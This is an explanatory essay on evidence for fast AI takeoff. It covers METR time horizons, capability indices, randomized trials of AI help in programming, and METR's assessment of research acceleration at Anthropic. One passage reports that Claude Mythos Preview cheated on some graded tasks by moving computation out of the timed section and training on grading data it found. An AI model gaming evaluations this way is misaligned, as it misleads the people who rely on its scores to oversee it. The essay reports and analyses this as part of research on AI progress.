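This is the most extreme form of the offense premise, but Bostrom offers it only as a hypothesis. The remedies he considers most seriously are far more effective policing, including intense surveillance, and far stronger global governance. Either a decisive act or a pivotal process might bring these about, and the hypothesis does not favor one over the other.

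Another of Bostrom's scenarios, the "safe first strike", is a nuclear version of the standoff between closely matched AI projects. He imagines that nuclear weapons had developed differently, so that whichever side attacked first could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Even a side that wanted peace would then have a reason to strike.

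## Benchmark trends: task length and general capability

The takeoff models rely on a measured pace of progress, which usually comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to each new AI model. A single benchmark rarely shows a long trend, because early models fail almost all of its tasks and later ones solve almost all of them. Two measures avoid this problem. One rates tasks by how long people take to complete them, which puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale. The other combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score.

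### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies the metric by noting that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any one of them, and that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

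METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals and times them on each task. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it generally uses an expert's estimate. Such tasks make up 29% of the 228, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

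The AI model then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% time horizon, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon equals 2^(α/β).

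Suppose *t* is in minutes, α is 3.6 and β is 0.6. The 50% horizon is then 64 minutes (2⁶). The model has a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a task of a little over four hours. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%, so the 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task also has to be a coherent whole, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as separate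 one-hour tasks.

METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knew the project would finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

### The pace since 2019

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

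Task length has since grown faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

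| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 40 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 34 months |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 25 months |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 20 months |

With a doubling every 3.6 months, task length grows about tenfold in a year (3.3 doublings). In the last column, a work week is 40 hours and a work year is 2,000, a 50-fold difference that requires 5.6 doublings. Faisal reports that the best models in the November update, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks about a work week long. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks a work year long around the middle of 2028.

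The falling doubling times could mean that growth will keep speeding up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains that many people expect this because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should need few new skills to do so over several months. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish tasks that take several weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years.

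The data can't yet clearly distinguish steady exponential growth from growth that keeps accelerating. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the step from a work week to a work year would take 16 months instead of 20. The horizon would become infinite after three years, but for the first year the two curves would be hard to tell apart. In early 2026, METR's estimates of the doubling time already ranged from three to four months, depending on which models it counted. The November figure falls within that range, so it is no sign of further acceleration. The simplest reading is that growth sped up around 2024 and has been roughly exponential since.

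Greenblatt's post also says he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. The arguments were that companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and that several training runs were much larger than GPT-4's. Progress turned out somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

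### How much the numbers can bear

Time-horizon estimates for recent models are much less certain than they appear on the trend line. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so many different curves fit its results about equally well.

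METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even an enlarged version of the suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update partly solve this problem, but Faisal notes that METR mostly had to estimate how long people would need for them.

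Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the horizons allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one expert typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest.

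An error that multiplies every task length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number too, so it doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would distort it. METR may have had stronger experts attempt the harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. If so, long tasks look shorter than they are, METR understates the newest models' horizons the most, and the true doubling time is shorter than reported. Estimated task times could produce an error in either direction. If experts overestimate how long week-long tasks take, some of the growth in the November update is not real.

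Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined another assumption in METR's equation, that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that follows the data, and estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their version is also better than the standard method at predicting results left out of the fit.

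The chart probably exaggerates part of the growth in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors had to cross most of the flat stretch. But the flat stretch can't explain the pace since then, because the later horizons are well above 30 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours six months later, which is a doubling every two and a half months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the exact pace means little, but nothing in it points to a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself, and METR's method does not assume it, because it estimates the horizons without using release dates.

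A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Todd gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of only about one hour. On the curve from the worked example, a model with a 50% horizon of a full work week would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR (2026) explains that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or unfair. If 2% of the tasks were broken, scores would stall at 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. An actor with only one attempt at disabling rivals would need 99% reliability, so a long 50% horizon is weak evidence for the means premise.

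### Work that a program can't check

Companies train models on the same kind of task that METR uses, because a program can reward success automatically. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the time horizon therefore measures exactly what the companies are working on. It counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most. Most of these were machine-learning tasks or hacking exercises, which OpenAI had said it was targeting in training. Succeeding at one or two more of the 14 would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably.

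METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons, so the growth is not limited to its own tasks. But METR's own tasks are much tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

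The November 2026 update included some tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

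Choosing a research direction is this kind of work. Developers have trouble teaching it with reinforcement learning because success is hard to define and can take months to confirm. As long as people have to make these choices, they limit the speed of research, so METR's judgment tasks are evidence that AI could not yet run the whole research loop in November 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons measured on companies' own work are far shorter than METR's trend implies, which supports the same conclusion.

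This evidence counts more against an explosion already being under way than against a later one. If judgment is the last thing holding back automated research, progress could speed up sharply once AI acquires it, and the time-horizon trend would give little warning because it mostly measures other abilities. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

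### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the research speedup from better models, covers a wider range of abilities than the time horizon. Epoch AI computes it from 37 benchmarks using item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

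A simplified example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose the natural logarithm of a model's odds of answering a question correctly equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 90%, which puts B about 2.2 units ahead of A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 70%, which puts C about 2.2 units ahead of B and so about 4.4 ahead of A. A and C can be compared because B took both tests. By repeating this across many models and benchmarks, Epoch can follow progress long after the early tests have become too easy.

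Unlike an hour of expert work, a point on the index has no meaning outside the index. The index ranks models well, but the distance between two scores depends on which benchmarks and formula it uses, so equal gains in points don't necessarily mean equal gains in what a model can do in the world.

Even so, the index and the time horizon broadly agree. Todd reports that Epoch believes the index began to rise faster in early 2024, about when time horizons also began to grow faster. This makes it less likely that the speedup is an artifact of METR's task suite, although both measures could partly reflect the same improvements in mathematics and programming.

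### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The model drew attention mainly for its ability to find security flaws, but it also seemed to break the trend in general capability. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the AECI, from internal and public benchmarks. On a chart of these scores, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos at about 161.

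Anthropic's earlier models had gained about 15.7 points a year, so eight points correspond to about six months of progress. Anthropic also fitted trend lines that change slope at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.6, growth afterward was 4.28 times as fast as before, or over eight months of progress in two months, but this figure depends almost entirely on a single new model. With the change at Opus 4.5, released a few months earlier, growth was only 1.86 times as fast.

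On AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, Mythos was a jump of half a year of progress or a little more. A jump would have to be several years to support the strongest version of the abruptness premise.

Mythos may not have been a jump compared with the whole field. Outside estimates put it close to the trend on Epoch's index, which includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier models had lagged behind on that index, so the leap past Anthropic's own trend could have been Anthropic catching up. As one of Todd's readers pointed out, the estimates are not an independent test, because they convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale.

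Todd lists four possible causes of the gain:

- It was a fluke, which is always possible with a single model.
- Anthropic increased the computing power for training by an unusually large amount.
- AI is learning general skills that make ever longer tasks easier.
- AI has made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress is about three times as fast.

The first two, which Todd finds most plausible, would produce a one-time gain, while the last two would permanently change the pace of progress. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. By one rough guess, Anthropic used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train it, close to the long-run trend in training compute for that date. If so, Mythos was an ordinary size for 2026, and Anthropic's previous models may have been small for their time. Anthropic attributed the gains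 it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, but it kept the details secret.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old AECI trend. This fits the explanation that Mythos departed from the trend because of its size, though the cause could also be a new training method that came too late for Opus 4.7.

The time horizons of late 2026 are more informative. A lasting fourfold speedup would have shortened the doubling time from between three and four months to less than one month. Even one doubling a month, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, would have produced a horizon of about 3,000 hours by October, or a year and a half of full-time work, and more than 1,300 hours if it started from the bottom of the confidence interval, at 5.3 hours. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months predicts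 about 56 hours, which is much closer, especially since METR had changed the task suite between the two estimates.

The fourfold speedup therefore did not last, but a smaller one may have. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). This is close to the 1.86 Anthropic had found when it placed the change at Opus 4.5. Mythos looks more like an early, somewhat high point on one company's steeper trend line than a leap.

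### Smooth progress, high speed and unknown leads

The best candidate for a jump in general capability equaled well under a year of earlier progress, and much larger training runs had not produced a bigger jump. This is evidence against the version of the abruptness premise in which AI suddenly leaps ahead, and it fits Christiano's expectation that developers build a slightly worse version of each system first. It is weaker evidence against Bensinger's view that AGI is a separate invention, though every gain from enlarging and refining existing models leaves less for such an invention to add.

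However, smooth averages can hide sudden changes. METR's trend summarizes more than 200 tasks and the ECI summarizes 37 benchmarks, so one ability could appear almost overnight while barely moving either. This matters because a dangerous attack may depend on one ability. A small step in a score could also have a large effect in the world, as Yudkowsky argues by comparing chimpanzees and people. Benchmarks can't settle whether he is right, because they measure performance on tests, not the consequences of that performance.

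The speed of progress on benchmarks gives the abruptness premise some support. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a law that took two years to draft and bring into force would apply to models with horizons a hundred times as long as those its drafters had in mind. But so far this pace holds mainly for tasks that a program can check.

The trends don't bear on the locality premise. METR's trend follows the best public model at each date, so it would look the same whether one company had made every leading model or five had taken turns. METR also doesn't measure every model. In spring 2026, its page gave no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. At the current pace, a six-month lead would mean a horizon about three times as long, but the doubling time doesn't show whether any company has such a lead.

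## Controlled trials of AI help in programming and research

Benchmarks measure what an AI can do alone on a task that someone else has prepared. The takeoff models depend instead on the research speedup, which is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI helps with the research. Much of that help still passes through people, who have to write instructions, wait for results and repair mistakes. A high benchmark score doesn't show how much time and effort this takes. One indication comes from a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, which reports that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

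Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't can also mislead. Enthusiasts adopt AI first, and they use it where they expect it to help, so a difference in speed could come from the people or the tasks rather than from AI. A randomized trial assigns access to AI by chance, either to people or to tasks. With enough people or tasks, the only systematic difference between the two groups is access to AI.

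### Early trials that found gains

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 56% less time. Google later tested three AI features with nearly 100 of its engineers on a more realistic task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, according to a summary of *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) in the newsletter Engineering Enablement.

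The largest experiments were run during developers' ordinary work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which gave a random subset of their developers an AI coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

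*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in each kind of trial. Writing a small web server is unlike most software work, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Counts of completed tasks come from real work, but they can rise without more work getting done if developers using AI split one change into several.

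### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues designed METR's own trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years of experience with their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

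Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, with AI randomly allowed on 136 and disallowed on 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
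|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed AI had cut it to 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Its lower end is close to zero, so the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them a fifth of their time.

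The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it cost them time.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
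- AI did worse in large and complicated projects.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

With only 16 developers, the trial was too small to test these causes separately, and Becker and colleagues call this part of the analysis speculative. But screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking AI output and doing nothing visible.

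Most of the five causes depend on the setting, and Becker and colleagues think AI could have substantially sped up work on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The trial also used tools from early 2025, and the longest time horizons have since grown to about a work week.

### The 2026 follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little help. The trial covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both groups' intervals include zero effect.

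METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept out of the trial some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

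Leaving out even one task of that kind can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to 17.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is only 5%.

Some of this selection already existed in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. METR probably made the problem worse by lowering pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second. Measurement also became harder. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to report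 how long each task had taken.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of 6% and raises it to 20% by adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment uses values chosen to favor a large speedup, to explore how much selection could matter, and the 20% is not meant as a best guess.

The bias should grow as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. In a *Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* that ended in August 2026, employees of an Indian IT firm did seven programming tasks in each of two 3.5-hour blocks. A fixed list stops participants from holding back tasks, but it is less realistic than METR's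 design.

One large estimate for the tools of 2026 comes from Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to its own engineers. AlgeriaTech reports that engineers who adopted the agents completed about 24% more code changes per day than they otherwise would have. The rollout was not a randomized trial, so this figure depends on assumptions about how much the adopters would have done without the agents. It also has the same weakness as every count of finished changes.

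### Felt speed and measured speed

According to METR, its 2025 trial is the only known study to compare felt and measured speed in the same people. The pattern is similar across different studies. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and developer productivity and classified 71% of the results based on perceptions as positive, compared with 54.5% of those based on objective measures. Part of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. Developers who disagree with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that AI made no difference or that it reduced their productivity.

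People may also be right about their speed and still overestimate what they gained. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may matter little to the project, and the researcher would never have built it without AI.

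Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

These errors affect the takeoff models. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% more research output per ECI point relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. If the real gain was twofold, the estimate falls to about 4%, less than a third of the 15% threshold. The 2025 trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. But we can't discount later surveys by the error it found, because the tools, the people and the questions have all changed.

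### When AI competes with researchers

Other experiments give the same task to AI agents and human experts working separately. METR's RE-Bench (2024) did this for research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI systems, and gave both the same amount of time. With two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025).

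*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar reversal when people and AI tried to reproduce the results of published AI research. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but the eight human participants, who had or were working toward a PhD in machine learning, overtook it after 24 hours. Their scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because they were still absorbing the paper. An AI that starts quickly and then stalls can save researchers time on small jobs, but it can't replace them on projects that last for weeks.

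Newer models have largely removed this human advantage on tasks that a program can score. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview on its own research-engineering tasks, which are separate from RE-Bench. It compared the model's scores with its estimates of what a skilled person would achieve in a given number of hours. On a task to make a piece of low-level code run faster, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work, and Mythos achieved a 399-fold speedup. The model also beat the 40-hour standard in forecasting data over time, but fell short of it in writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

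In some runs Mythos cheated. It moved the computation out of the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task it found the grading data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs, which it could catch because it knew what a valid solution looked like. Such cheating is harder to catch in research where nobody knows the answer yet.

Anthropic did not run these tasks when it later assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It still found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI, and it judged the model far from able to replace its researchers. So two years after RE-Bench, AI that beats experts at well-defined research tasks has not produced the acceleration expected under the abruptness premise.

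### Faster coding and faster research

One reason AI can speed up coding more than it speeds up research is that research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week on coding and AI doubles the speed of that part alone. The week's work then takes 80% as long, so the researcher is 1.25 times as productive. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only 1.67 times as productive.

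The whole field also speeds up by less than its individual researchers do. In Jones's equation with λ at 0.5, raising research effort by 25% speeds up progress by only about 12%. Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling each person's productivity. The productivity trials described here all measured programming, so even a perfect estimate from them would leave most of the steps to a research speedup unmeasured.

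No published randomized trial appears to have tested whether AI speeds up AI research itself. Researchers could give similar teams the same chips and the same goal, such as training the best small model, and let only some teams use AI. Teams would be expensive to recruit, and many would probably refuse to work without AI, as METR's developers did. METR has instead looked for signs of acceleration in public records. In 2026 it classified the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and examined how often people report discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. These records cover real discoveries but have no comparison group without AI.

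A trial would also need to last long enough for research ideas to succeed or fail. If it took a year and time horizons kept growing tenfold annually, the tools it tested would be far behind the best ones by the time it ended.

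## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies can notice their own research speeding up without running a trial. They have benchmark scores for models they haven't released, and they know how much computing power went into each model, how many people worked on it and how much those people used AI. But they have no comparison group that works without AI, so to estimate AI's effect they have to judge how fast research would have gone without it. The companies also decide which figures outsiders see.

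### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine data of this kind. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

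METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement supporting the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
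|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year, so a pace 1.9 times as fast would add about 30 points a year. A year at that pace would bring as much progress as 23 months did before. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, a year would bring as much as 17 months did, and at 1.1 times, hardly more than a normal year.

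METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate how much it has sped up since. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their models look better in the comparison than they are.

A single jump can also raise the average pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of several unreleased models on METR's chart rule out this explanation. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was one step up and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

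On LessWrong, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Over one year, a four-point jump plus that slope produces about the same gain as a slope 1.9 times as steep with no jump. The jump would not recur the following year, so Anthropic would gain about 26 points instead of 30. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore be temporary, but probably not all of it.

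Even a lasting acceleration can have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration in the best scores on its index to April 2024, when AI agents were far too weak to do much research. That speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

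### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80% of it. It thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, is not the cause.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI. This is the research speedup required as an input to the takeoff models, and it is smaller than the overall twofold acceleration. With the same AI share, an overall acceleration of 1.3 gives a research speedup of about 1.2, and an acceleration of 3 gives about 2.1.

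METR's reasons for the 80% are not public. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. METR's judgment deserves more weight than a company's unsupported claim, because METR saw the data and was free to disclose that Anthropic had withheld some of it. But nobody else can check the inference that AI caused the faster progress.

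Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress might attract investors but might also alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether Anthropic would want to overstate or understate the result.

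### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic also has to track its pace of progress under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules for increasingly capable models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for automated research in detail. Anthropic meets the threshold if either a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company does not think is close, or progress accelerates dramatically, with one year bringing as much as two would at the baseline rate.

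For that second route, Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Whether progress meets the threshold can depend on the baseline. In the example above, progress is twice as fast as before but only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so it meets the threshold only when compared with the past. People who agree on all the measurements could therefore still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

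Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed this argument and accepted the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

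METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

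By August, partial automation had become the main issue. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version of the same report. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

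METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers who worked on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

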